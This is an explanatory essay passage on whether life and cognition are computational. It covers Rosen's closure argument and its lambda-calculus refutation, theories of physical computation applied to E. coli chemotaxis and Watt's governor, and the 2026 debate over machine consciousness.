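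Adams has the stronger case about what kind of explanation the behaviour needs. Nishi's two pressures account for the slime mould's slower and faster crossings without anything in the cell being *about* quinine. Levin and his co-authors reply that researchers should try the methods of behavioural science on unfamiliar systems and see where they help. They did help with *Physarum*, since the caffeine test comes from research on animals. But a method's usefulness doesn't prove that its subjects are of one kind, just as engineers can use the same wave equations for sound and light.

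*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* argues that disputes about plant intelligence are mostly about words and frameworks rather than evidence. For example, when an insect wounds a leaf of thale cress, a chemical signal sets off waves of calcium that trigger defences in distant leaves. Scientists agree that this happens but disagree about whether to call it cognitive. With the peas, however, the facts are in doubt.

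### What the experiments can decide between the two accounts

Both accounts predict that a slime mould could learn, so habituation supports neither over the other. An information theorist can treat the stored quinine or the shape of the tubes as a variable that correlates with the bridges the mould has crossed. An enactivist can describe the same tubes as the result of a living body's history. If chemists built a gel that followed Nishi's equations, it would also habituate. Farnsworth and colleagues would say that the gel processed information. Enactivists would deny that it was cognitive, because it would not have to work to keep itself going. More measurements of the gel would not resolve that disagreement.

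The experiments can test narrower claims that each side makes. If *Stentor* were adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, we would expect it to become more likely to detach as a spreading poison harmed it more. Its chance of detaching was 50% after every contraction, which gives no sign of such an increase, but Dexter and colleagues did not measure how much harm the cells suffered.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account requires a measure of survival, but in the slime mould experiment Boisseau and colleagues recorded crossing times and the shapes of the extensions, not whether habituated cells lived longer. To find out, researchers could use fusion to give untrained slime moulds a tolerance of quinine, or of a repellent that really is harmful, and compare how long they survive in surroundings where that tolerance is useful and where it is dangerous.

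## Whether living organisation can be computed

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought that mathematics could settle whether a computer could reproduce everything that makes an organism alive, which experiments on learning cannot do. From 1958 he developed an abstract description of what every organism does, and in *Life Itself* (1991) he argued that no Turing machine can fully simulate a system that fits this description. If he was right, computer models of autopoiesis, such as the one Varela, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974, leave out something essential.

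### Metabolism, repair and replication

For anything in a cell, Rosen asked what made it. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out his equations. Metabolism is a function f that turns food, A, into products, B:

B = f(A).

Rosen borrowed two terms from Aristotle. The material cause of B is A, the material B is made from. The efficient cause is f, which makes B from A. In a real cell, f would be roughly the enzymes, together with structures such as the membrane that keep them in one place.

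Enzymes wear out, so the cell needs a second function, Φ, which makes new f out of the products of metabolism. Rosen called this repair:

f = Φ(B).

Φ also needs a maker, and Rosen called the making of Φ replication, although it is not the copying of DNA. If replication needed a separate maker, that maker would need one too, and so on without end. Rosen's solution was to let B, which the cell already produces, do the job:

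Φ = B(f).

Rosen regarded closure to efficient causation as the defining property of life. In a system with this property, every component that makes something is itself made by something inside the system, though the system still takes in food from outside. He called such systems (M,R)-systems, for metabolism and repair.

Rosen justifies treating a product b as a function with the evaluation map at b, which takes any repair function Φ to Φ(b), the metabolism it makes from b. If no two possible repair functions make the same metabolism from b, this map can be inverted. The inverse takes a metabolism f to the one repair function Φ that could have made it from b, so b determines how to get from f to Φ.

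A small arithmetic example shows how this works. Let foods and products be the numbers 0 to 4, with every result replaced by its remainder on division by 5. Each possible metabolism multiplies its food by a fixed number k. Each possible repair function has a fixed number m and turns a product b into the metabolism with k = m × b. A cell with k = 4 that receives food 2 makes product 3, the remainder of 8. To remake the cell's metabolism from that product, the repair function must satisfy m × 3 = 4. Only m = 3 does, because 9 leaves a remainder of 4.

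If the possible repair functions also included those that add a constant, so that k = m × b + n, five of them would make k = 4 from the product 3, and the product would no longer determine which one the cell needs. The loop therefore closes only if the possible repair functions are suitably limited, and it is unclear whether real cells meet this condition. Mossio and colleagues also find it biologically implausible that replication uses f as its raw material, since cells need enzymes to make DNA and RNA but don't use them as the raw material.

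### Three reactions that make their own catalysts

Juan-Carlos Letelier, Athel Cornish-Bowden and colleagues proposed a chemical example in which three raw materials, S, T and U, arrive from outside and take part in three reactions.

| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| S + T → ST | STU |
| ST + U → STU | SU |
| S + U → SU | STU |

The first reaction is the metabolism. Its catalyst, STU, gradually breaks down, and the second reaction makes more of it. The second reaction's catalyst, SU, also breaks down, and the third reaction makes more SU. STU also catalyses the third reaction, so no fourth reaction is needed to make another catalyst. The three reactions therefore produce both of the catalysts they need.

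In 2010 Gabriel Piedrafita and colleagues simulated this system on a computer with ordinary equations for reaction rates. If it started with enough catalyst, the system settled into steady production even though its catalysts kept breaking down. Otherwise production stopped. The system also recovered after losing all of one catalyst, because STU can make new SU from S and U, and SU can make new STU from whatever ST is left.

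The simulation shows that a computer can model a system that produces all its own catalysts. It is weaker evidence that Rosen's exact equations can be computed. According to Mossio and colleagues, Letelier's group tried to apply the replication map itself to a simple metabolism and admitted that the attempt failed.

### The flaw in Rosen's proof

Rosen's proof concerns mechanisms, by which he meant systems that a list of states describes completely and that a computer can therefore simulate. Chu and Ho (2006) reconstruct it in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*. Rosen used a version of the loop in which f has two jobs, making B from A and making Φ from B. He assumed that in a mechanism each job belongs to a separate part. If the loop is a mechanism, f must then consist of two parts, and Φ has to make both. Φ now has two jobs, so it must also consist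 of two parts, and something has to make each of those. However often one repeats the division, some part has nothing to make it. Rosen concluded that the loop cannot be a mechanism.

The argument is weak where it assumes that each job has its own part. A car's engine drives the wheels and heats the cabin, but it has no separate parts for the two jobs. In the chemical example, STU catalyses two reactions, and a simulation can easily represent this by using the same concentration in two equations.

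Chu and Ho's counterexample is a machine built in a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life. Suppose the machine occupies the left half of a grid, the right half is blank, and some cell on the left helps carry out the machine's task. If the machine were on the right and the left half were blank, that cell would contribute nothing. What a cell does therefore depends on the rest of the grid, so even an ordinary machine fails Rosen's test.

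A. H. Louie, a mathematician and former student of Rosen's, declared this criticism "null and void", and Chu and Ho defended it in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007). In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), Chu and Ho wrote that there was no convincing example of a living system in a computer, and no hard argument that life cannot be modelled as a computational process.

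### Writing the loop as a program

Mossio and colleagues went further and solved Rosen's equations by computable means. They used the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s and that can express exactly what Turing machines can compute. In its untyped form, any expression can be a function, an input or a result, depending on its position. B can therefore be both the product of f and the maker of Φ. If xy means "x applied to y", Rosen's equations are

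fA = B, ΦB = f, Bf = Φ.

Replacing Φ with Bf, and then B with fA, leaves a single equation:

f = ((fA)f)(fA).

A solution is a fixed point, meaning something that an operation leaves unchanged, as halving a number and adding 1 leaves 2 unchanged. The lambda calculus contains an expression, Y, that produces a fixed point for any operation G:

YG = G(YG).

If G turns x into ((xA)x)(xA), then f = YG solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from f.

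This disproves the claim that closure alone makes the equations impossible to compute, but the solution is a poor model of metabolism. Computing f requires first computing f, so a computer would run forever without producing anything. Mossio and colleagues accept that the solution may have no biological interest, but they note that there are unlimited others and suggest looking for three programs that each write the next. Programmers have written such rings, some with more than a hundred programs, in which each program prints the source code of the next and the last prints the first.

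Such rings also help to answer a possible defence of Rosen, who counted a process as simulable only if a Turing machine could carry it out and then halt. A loop that maintains itself does not halt, but every step of it can still be computable. In a ring of programs, each program halts once it has printed the next.

Other defenders argued that Rosen's loop is impredicative, meaning that it defines something by reference to a collection that includes it. "The tallest person in the room" is a harmless example. Mossio and colleagues reply that the loop is circular but not impredicative, and that impredicative definitions can be computable. They cite System F, a formal language that allows such definitions and in which every program halts. Two of the defenders, Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, later accepted that impredicative definitions can be computable.

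In 2016 Michael Palmer and colleagues looked for a type of automaton that could represent the loop. Neither a finite-state machine, which has only a fixed set of states, nor a stream X-machine, which adds a memory, could capture its self-reference. They proposed giving the loop's components separate X-machines that run in parallel and exchange messages, so that no machine has to refer to itself. This is still ordinary computation, because one Turing machine can simulate several machines by taking their steps in turn. They offered it as a design for future software and did not build a working model of a cell.

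Rosen's claim that closure cannot be simulated therefore fails, but his description of an organism as a system that makes its own makers does not depend on that claim. He was also right, as Mossio and colleagues accept, that computers differ from organisms in this way. When a computer runs a ring of programs, the processor executes them all, and none of them makes the processor. Mossio and colleagues suspect that a complete model of life may be non-computable for other reasons, such as the turbulent chemistry inside cells, but acknowledge there is no formal argument for this.

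### Constraints that maintain one another

In 2015 Mossio and Maël Montévil described a kind of closure that does not rely on Rosen's proof. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) explains this closure by separating the processes in an organism from the constraints on them. A constraint limits or channels a process without being used up by it. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged.

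This distinction depends on the timescale. An enzyme survives the reaction it speeds up, but over hours or days it breaks down, and the cell has to make another. The processes that replace it depend on other constraints, such as ribosomes. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set for its production or repair, and at least one other depends on it. The water cycle isn't closed in this sense. Water moves from rain to rivers to the sea to clouds, but this movement doesn't build the hills that channel the rivers.

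Maintaining constraints takes energy. Burning fuel pushes a piston only because the walls of a cylinder confine the gas, and building those walls also takes work. The biologist Stuart Kauffman pointed out that organisms use energy to build the structures that direct their use of energy. Constraint closure therefore requires a constant supply of energy from outside.

Biologists can test for constraint closure by disabling one constraint and checking whether the others deteriorate. STU and SU would pass this test, since each is needed to make the other. The definition of constraint closure does not imply that such a system cannot be simulated.

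Jaeger and colleagues accept the lambda calculus result, but they think it misses something about physical construction. They cite the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr's "starting problem": each of the components that build a cell needs the others to be present before it can start working. This is a real puzzle about how life began, but it doesn't prevent simulation, because a programmer can start a model with all its parts in place, just as a new cell inherits working parts from its parent.

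### Three separate claims

Arguments about life and computation often switch between three claims: that no algorithm can calculate what a process does, that nobody can predict its outcome, and that the process is not itself a computation.

The first claim is the strongest. In 1936 Turing gave the standard example of a problem that always has a correct answer but that no algorithm solves in every case. Suppose a program H could determine whether any program halts when it receives its own text as input. A programmer could write a program D that runs H on any program it receives, then runs for ever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs for ever". Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

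The second claim can be true even when each step is easy to calculate, as in the Game of Life. A Game of Life pattern can act as a Turing machine, so there is no general method for working out whether a starting pattern will ever produce a particular arrangement. Random events are unpredictable in another way. Physicists can calculate the chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, but not when it will decay.

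| Claim about a process | Example | Does it stop a computer from simulating the process? |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can calculate it | A device that answered every halting question correctly | Yes |
| Nobody can predict its outcome in advance | A Game of Life pattern, or radioactive decay | No, because a computer can carry out the steps or reproduce the probabilities |
| It is not itself a computation | A storm | No, because weather forecasters simulate storms |

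Rosen's argument relied on the first claim. What remains of the argument supports at most the third claim, which depends on what it takes for a physical system to compute.

### Working out what is relevant

Living things face an unlimited number of facts and have to pick out and act on the few that matter. A bird choosing a nest site, for example, could consider the height of the tree, the wind, nearby predators, or the number of clouds in the sky. Jaeger and colleagues call this ability relevance realisation and argue that no algorithm can do it.

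In their account, an algorithm works only in a "small world", where someone has already specified what can count as an input and what counts as success. Chess is an example, because the rules fix the starting position, the legal moves and the goal. Organisms live in a "large world", where problems do not come defined in this way. Before a bird can compare nest sites by any rule, something has to settle which features to compare.

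Rules of thumb don't solve the problem, because the organism first has to recognise which rule suits the situation. If another algorithm makes that choice, it needs its own list of candidates, and something has to draw up that list. Relevant things also have no shared property to search for, since what matters in one situation can be useless in another. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that turning an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one cannot itself be an algorithm. They hold that every organism, including bacteria, does this, and that agency and cognition are therefore not fundamentally computational.

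Jaeger and colleagues' own account of bacteria makes this hard to accept. They describe a bacterium's movement towards nutrients as an evolved automatism with very little flexibility. Its receptors already determine which chemicals it can respond to, so natural selection has stopped the regress, much as a programmer stops it for a program. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that a program's goals come from outside, whereas a bacterium's come from its need to keep producing itself. That difference may be important, but it concerns where goals come from, not what an algorithm can calculate.

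The regress also affects any method that must consult a complete list before acting, whether or not the method is an algorithm. It does not arise for a system that responds without consulting one. In a simulation by Egbert and colleagues, bacteria moved away from a toxin that no part of the cell detected. They moved because the toxin slowed their metabolism. The modellers had specified the chemistry but had not given the cells a list of dangers.

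Jaeger and colleagues make a stronger argument about evolution, that nobody can list its possible outcomes in advance, let alone give their probabilities. Feathers, for instance, probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly, and a biologist listing the uses of early feathers might well have left out flight. But a simulation does not need such a list. The rules of the Game of Life mention only live and dead cells, yet they produce gliders, which nobody had to list beforehand.

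Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the real world has no fixed set of basic states comparable to live and dead cells. But they acknowledge that all existing physical theories start by defining a space of possible states, even if it has infinitely many dimensions. Their claim would therefore require physics to be incomplete in a particular way, which they do not show. They also compare their argument to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. That theorem limits what a set of axioms can prove and does not imply that any physical process is impossible to simulate.

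A blog review of the paper, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, cites a result by Santiago Hernández-Orozco and colleagues that fits this reply. They found that a computational system can show strongly open-ended evolution only if its future behaviour is undecidable. Open-ended evolution can therefore be unpredictable even in a system that is computational throughout. The blogger concludes that life is hypercomputation, meaning computation that no Turing machine can perform. But unpredictable evolution does not require hypercomputation, and there is no evidence that any physical device can perform it.

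Jaeger and colleagues accept that a program can mimic relevance realisation to some extent, but argue that none can capture it completely. A program that handled ill-defined problems well would therefore not refute this claim. To make it testable, they would have to identify something organisms do that no program can do.

### Whether the mind needs something non-computable

Computer scientists have built robots whose behaviour resembles that of simple animals, which suggests that much of cognition is computable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, accept this and ask whether everything a mind does is computable. They stress that a system can be modelled computationally without being a computer. For example, James Watt's governor regulates a steam engine through the movement of spinning weights, and engineers can calculate that movement even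 though the governor performs no calculations.

In one example from electronics, Michael Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary search to develop transistor circuits that steered a robot by vision. They tested the circuits directly on a chip, so the search could exploit any physical effect that helped. When they moved a successful circuit to another chip, or to another part of the same chip, it performed much worse. Algorithms and simplified circuits based on the team's analysis of it did not reproduce its behaviour.

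The chip example shows that a working controller can depend on details of its material that engineers would normally ignore. It does not show that those details are non-computable, since a more complete model of the chip's physics might have succeeded. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands say only that it is difficult to imagine separating the behaviour from the material.

Their main test case is agency, by which they mean a system's capacity to determine, at least in part, what it does. They argue that if every cognitive process is a computable mechanism, each state follows from earlier ones and an agent has nothing left to decide. They contrast the machines in Turing's 1936 paper that run automatically with his choice machines, which stop at certain points until an outside operator chooses how to continue. An organism has no such operator, so they conjecture that living things began, at some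 stage of evolution, to exploit a non-computable feature of the physical world. This feature's influence would have to be small, because an organism also needs reliable mechanisms to survive.

The argument conflates computability with causation. In a deterministic world, no decision would be independent of earlier states, even if no algorithm could calculate what followed from them. Randomness would break the chain of causes, but the agent would not control a choice that depended on the decay of an atom either. Many philosophers hold instead that an agent decides when its own reasons and preferences cause what it does. On that view, a computable process could be a decision. Even if the view is wrong, a non-computable ingredient would not obviously help.

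Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands present their proposal as a conjecture and note that nobody has proved that undecidability exists in nature. The known proofs concern mathematical models of physical systems and rely on some form of infinity, such as unlimited space or perfect precision. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands suggest looking for a biological or cognitive phenomenon that clearly violates computability. Behaviour alone could never show such a violation, because some program can reproduce any finite record of behaviour, if only by storing the whole record. The evidence would have to include a well-tested physical law with non-computable consequences and a demonstration that organisms use it.

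## Whether organisms compute or are only described as computing

Whether *E. coli* computes when it swims towards food depends on what makes a physical object a computer, and philosophers disagree about that. A computer can simulate an organism, but it can also simulate a storm, so a simulation does not show that the thing simulated is a computer.

### Walls, rocks and mappings

Turing's machines are mathematical objects, while cells and silicon chips are physical, so an account of physical computation has to connect the two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, Putnam's early proposal was that an object performs a computation if someone can map its physical states to the computation's states so that changes in one match changes in the other.

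A rock warming in the morning sun passes through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. Someone who labels the first and third 0 and the others 1 can say that the rock has produced the sequence 0101. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, produces the same sequence if its output feeds back into its input, so the rock's labeled states match the gate's.

In 1988 Putnam argued more generally that every ordinary physical system exposed to its surroundings implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a system keeps entering new physical states, so each step of the automaton can be paired with a new one. If the automaton also has inputs and outputs, the system has to match those, but there is no further constraint on its inner workings. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) recount in *From Maps to Metabolism* that Putnam therefore concluded that functionalism "would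 imply behaviourism", the view that only outward behaviour matters. He was rejecting his own earlier functionalist theory of pain.

The philosopher John Searle argued similarly in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them matches the structure of the word-processing program Wordstar. By the mapping definition, the wall is running Wordstar, and a big enough wall is running any program that a brain might run.

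Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably stop a wall from counting as a computer, but he saw a deeper problem. A carburettor is defined by its physical effect, so it can be made of brass or steel, whereas a computer is defined by having states that count as 0s and 1s. Searle held that states count as 0s and 1s only for someone who treats them that way. Similarly, people might find a natural object shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only if somebody uses it as one. In his view, biologists could find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but they could not discover that the brain computes. He compared asking how the brain computes to asking how a nail computes the distance it has to travel into the wood.

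He also used the 1959 study of the frog's eye, which Maturana co-wrote, as an example of a good explanation. It describes which cells respond to which edges and movements, and people don't consider it incomplete for leaving out a program.

The comparison with chairs works better for laptops than for cells. A person has to read a laptop's voltages as numbers, but CheY-P changes how a bacterium's motors turn whether or not anybody reads its level. That effect could still be just chemistry rather than computation, and deciding which it is requires a definition of computation that does not depend on the labels people assign.

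### The right causal structure

The philosopher David Chalmers agreed that implementation needed a better account, but he did not accept that rocks run every program. In *On implementing a computation* (1994), he proposed that a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. He used this account to answer Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

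According to *Computation Implementation Cognition*, Chalmers requires an object's transitions to be reliable and to mirror every step that the computation could take. Putnam's rock fails because it matches only a single run. Its temperature rises only while the sun shines, and at the same temperature in the evening it would cool. When the rock warms from temperature T to T+1, the sun causes the change, not the rock's being at T.

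Chalmers also requires the parts of the computation to correspond to separate physical parts. For example, a computation might have three on/off elements in a ring, each copying its neighbour's previous state. An object that implements it must have three distinct parts, and the copying rule must hold from all eight possible starting states. A rock passing through four successive temperatures meets neither condition.

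The computer scientist Mark Bishop disputed this reply in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He asked how steps that a system never takes could affect what it experiences while it runs, if consciousness depends on computation. This is a difficulty for theories of experience but less of one for theories of computation, because unused steps clearly matter to what a system computes. For example, a calculator that displays 4 whichever keys one presses is not adding, even though it gives the right answer to 2 + 2.

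The causal account denies that the rock computes 0101, but it still implies that everything computes something, because everything has some causal structure. The Brains Blog's *Does Computation Require Representation?* makes this objection to all mapping accounts, including those with causal conditions. Neal Anderson and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini have proposed a stricter test, in which a physical state must reveal no more about the course of the computation than the computational state it stands for. The rock also fails this test, because its temperature shows whether a 0 is the first or the second in the sequence, which the symbol 0 alone does not.

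### Mechanisms that have the function of computing

Piccinini and another philosopher, Marcin Miłkowski, define computation in terms of mechanisms instead of mappings. A mechanism is a set of organised parts, each with a function, like the heart and vessels that circulate blood. On their account, a mechanism computes if its function is to manipulate states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states, not on the particular material. Cogs or voltages can do addition, but digestion has to break down food, so a stomach is not a computer. In *Physical Computation*, Piccinini (2018) argues that computation in this sense does not require representation.

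The mechanistic account also allows for miscomputation. If a computer breaks and gives a wrong answer, the mechanistic account implies that it has failed to do what it is for, while the causal account implies that it has correctly computed some other function.

The chemotaxis pathway of *E. coli* passes these tests. Its parts have functions, since chemotaxis helps bacteria outgrow their competitors. It turns signals from several nutrients into one quantity, the activity of CheA, and compares the present with the recent past. In simplified form, the methylation that records this past follows the rule

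dm/dt = k(a₀ − a),

where m is the methylation level, a is CheA's activity, a₀ is its resting activity and k sets the speed. The methylation level therefore adds up past departures from the resting activity. This is integration, a typical operation of analog computers, which work with continuous quantities. An engineer could carry out the same rule with voltages and use it to steer a small submarine.

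A bacterium without working CheZ could not remove phosphate from CheY-P, so it would tumble almost constantly, which is a miscomputation. When *E. coli* swims towards MeAsp, which it cannot digest, it is not miscomputing, because the pathway is working normally.

According to the mechanistic account, most of the cell's chemistry is not computation. Enzymes that digest lactose, for example, have to supply the cell with energy and material, which no other medium could do in their place. The account thus conflicts with the views of Lloyd and Reilly, who counted every metabolic bond as an operation, and of Searle, who found no computation in nature. The simulated bacterium of Egbert and colleagues is harder to classify because the same catalyst both keeps the cell going and sets how often it tumbles.

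Bishop and Nasuto object that even a mechanism's computation depends on an observer. Their example is a gate that outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR. A gene that is active only when two proteins are present could be a cellular equivalent.

Nothing in the gene determines whether to call it AND or OR, because the name depends on whether presence and activity are labeled 1 or 0. But "active only if both inputs are present" and "inactive if either input is absent" describe the same fact, so a mechanist can say that the computation is whatever stays the same when an observer swaps the labels. On this view, AND and OR are not different computations until something else, such as a larger circuit, gives the labels a role.

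### The steam-engine governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used a device of James Watt's to argue that cognition might not be computation. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms hinged to it. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. When it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens. If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle,

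d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arm and r is the friction. At a steady speed the arms settle where cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms 30 centimetres long, a spindle that turns 77 times a minute holds them at 60°, and one that turns 10% faster holds them at about 66°.

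Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary one that measures the engine's speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction, moves the valve and starts again. Watt's governor has no such steps, because the engine's speed and the arms' angle continuously influence each other. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands report that an algorithmic governor would work much worse than the mechanical one. They also hold that no material thing is computational in itself, which leaves the difference between a calculator and a rock unexplained.

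Van Gelder argued that the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, does not compute because the governor and the engine continuously influence each other. The same reasoning applies to *E. coli*. As the bacterium swims, it changes the concentration it senses, and that concentration changes how it swims. This continuous mutual influence is good evidence that neither the governor nor the bacterium runs a digital program, but it does not rule out analog computation.

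Between input and output, the bacterium combines several signals and compares the result with a stored record, while the governor's arms pass a single quantity straight to the valve. Calling the governor's process a one-step computation would mean that the float that shuts off water in a toilet cistern also computes. The governor probably does not compute under the mechanistic account, although the account's supporters have no exact rule for how much processing is enough.

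| Account | Rock in the sun | *E. coli*'s pathway | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Computes almost anything | Computes almost anything | Computes almost anything |
| Causal structure | Computes something, but not 0101 | Computes | Computes |
| Mechanistic | Does not compute | Computes, in analog form | Probably does not compute |

### Five accounts of mind

A theory of physical computation does not say whether computing is enough for a mind. The main accounts of cognition answer that question differently.

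| Account | What cognition is | Where meaning comes from | Must a mind be alive? | Would a perfect simulation think? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical computationalism | Computation over internal states | The states' roles or their links to the world; supporters disagree | No | Yes, if it has the right functional organisation |
| Informational account of life | Using information to select and respond | Correlations that help a system persist | Disputed, since some nonliving systems also use information | Yes if life is itself computation; otherwise only if the simulation uses information to persist |
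| Autopoietic theory | Effective action by a self-producing system | An observer's description | Yes | No, because nothing in it produces itself physically |
| Enactivism | Sense-making | The organism's concern for its own continuation | Usually yes | No, unless the machine itself is precarious and adaptive |
| Mechanistic computationalism | Computation by a mechanism with that function | A separate theory has to explain it | No | Only if the machine has the right mechanism, and if computation is enough for thought |

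The camps overlap more than the table suggests. Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst argue that Maturana and Varela's autopoietic theory allows computation without representation. The two sides had seemed to have nothing in common because classical computationalists, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, held that computation requires representation, while Maturana and Varela denied that organisms work by representing the world.

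When a bacterium senses sugar, the sugar triggers a change in a receptor, and each later protein in the pathway changes as its own structure determines. Maturana and Varela describe all living systems this way. If computing requires only states that change by rule, the pathway computes without containing a description of sugar. Maturana and Varela's theory still differs from the computational one about functions. Their 1972 essay treats purposes as something an observer adds, and if functions are like purposes, whether a cell has miscomputed also depends on the observer.

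Maturana and Varela agree with functionalists that the same organisation could exist in other materials. Kolchinsky and Wolpert agree with enactivists that meaning depends on a system's continued existence. Bourgine and Stewart, who work in the autopoietic tradition, allow that a robot could be cognitive without being alive. Agüera y Arcas agrees with enactivists that life and mind are continuous, but he thinks so because he regards life as computation, which they reject.

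### The dispute over consciousness in machines

Similar disagreements arise in a recent debate about whether artificial systems could be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins concluded from long conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude that it was conscious. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, replied that fluent language is no longer a reliable sign of inner experience.

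Searle had earlier pointed out that a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet. The usual reply is that a simulated calculation is a real calculation. The comparison with rain therefore can't show whether a simulation could be conscious until we know whether consciousness is more like rain or arithmetic.

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tried to avoid that question by examining computation instead. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but the paper does not speak for the company (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). In Lerchner's view, physics can make a circuit settle into stable voltages, but only a conscious agent, the "mapmaker", can treat a range of voltages as one symbol. The same series of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards or a list of share prices. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes consciousness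 and so cannot produce it. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical make-up, but not because of its program.

The genetic code is a problem for Lerchner's argument. Six triplets lead a ribosome to add arginine, so the cell's machinery treats them as equivalent, and it did so for billions of years before anyone described the code. Lerchner could reply that this is only chemistry, and that the word "equivalent" is ours. But the same is true of a transistor, and Ma and Kanai (2026) note in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that a transistor switches regardless of what anyone calls its voltages. They accept that labels depend on observers but deny that causal organisation does.

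Bishop and Nasuto support Lerchner but say more about which physical processes matter. They argue that consciousness depends on metabolism, because only a system that has to keep producing itself has anything at stake. Nasuto and colleagues connected cultured rat neurons to a mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent back commands, but the robot showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue is not enough unless it is part of a self-maintaining whole. The experiment is weak evidence for this, since a small culture of neurons might lack understanding for many other reasons.

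Their other evidence comes from *Stentor coeruleus*, the species that swam away in the failed 1967 replication of Jennings's experiment. Recent work shows that it habituates to repeated mechanical stimulation. Habituation involves calcium signals and changes to receptors on the cell's surface, and a cell can pass the habituated state on when it divides. Bishop and Nasuto say that this chemistry is itself the learning, with no program involved. A mechanist could agree about the chemistry and add that it computes, as the chemotaxis pathway does.

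Bishop and Nasuto also argue that "the right causal organisation" is an abstract category, so someone has to decide which systems belong to it. But "self-maintaining metabolism" is a category too. If people can discover that a cell has a metabolism without creating that fact, they might also be able to discover its causal organisation. Bishop and Nasuto rely on Rosen and on Louie's later proofs for their claim that living organisation is more than mechanism. But Rosen's equations have been solved in the lambda calculus, which undermines any inference from closure to non-computability.

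Seth defends a more cautious position, biological naturalism. Dror, Bergerbest and Salti write in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* that he doubts the functions relevant to consciousness can be separated from the biological processes that carry them out. He does not rule out conscious artefacts, but thinks they would have to be lifelike in some relevant way.

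Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a position between Seth and the functionalists, called biological computationalism. They hold that brains do compute, but in a special way with three features:

- Continuous changes and discrete events affect each other.
- Processes at different scales, from molecules to whole networks, cannot be separated.
- The system's activity reshapes its structure, and its structure shapes its activity.

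Present digital computers lack the features that Milinkovic and Aru consider necessary for consciousness, though future machines might have them. Dror and colleagues object that the two have not fully explained why these features are necessary. *E. coli* illustrates the problem. Its continuously varying CheY-P level triggers discrete tumbles, which in turn change the signal it receives, but few people would infer from this that it is conscious.

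Dror and colleagues propose a middle way that replaces the biological definition of an individual with an informational one. They take it from David Krakauer and colleagues, who define an individual as something that carries information from its past into its future. If S is a system's present state, E its environment and S′ the system's next state, then

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S).

The first term on the right measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one. The second, a transfer entropy, measures how much information about the environment improves that prediction. A system that maintains itself should have a high first term, whatever it is made of. Dror and colleagues add that a conscious individual must also fit each new input into its own history, so that past experience changes how it responds.

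This makes part of the question measurable, but the measure includes too much. A disk that keeps a million random bits overnight has a first term of a million bits and a second term of zero, yet it does nothing to maintain itself. Magnetised iron's response also depends on its history. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test of whether information helps a system persist would exclude the disk more easily.

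### The functionalist reply

Kanai and Ma (2026) defend a revised functionalism in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. In their earlier work, two internal states counted as the same if no future series of inputs could lead them to produce different outputs. This definition needs no observer's labels, but it has the awkward consequence that a lookup table listing the right response to every possible series of inputs would have the same states as a brain that behaved identically. To cover every series of 100 yes/no inputs, the table would need about 10³⁰ entries.

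They now also require the internal parts to match. If disturbing one part of a brain would change the activity of other parts in a certain way, disturbing the corresponding part of the machine must have the corresponding effects. The lookup table fails this test. If consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any system organised that way shares the relevant conscious properties, even if people call it a simulation. Someone who denies that a particular simulation is conscious must therefore say which part of the organisation is missing.

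Kanai and Ma do not claim that existing machines meet the condition. A conventional computer simulating a brain passes the numbers for many different neurons through the same few circuits, so its physical parts may not affect one another as neurons do. They accept that a digital simulation might fail if consciousness depends on metabolic cycles. Their view is therefore closer to Bishop and Nasuto's than the labels suggest, since both pairs deny that matching behaviour is enough for consciousness. The two pairs disagree about whether a conscious system also has to make and maintain its own parts.

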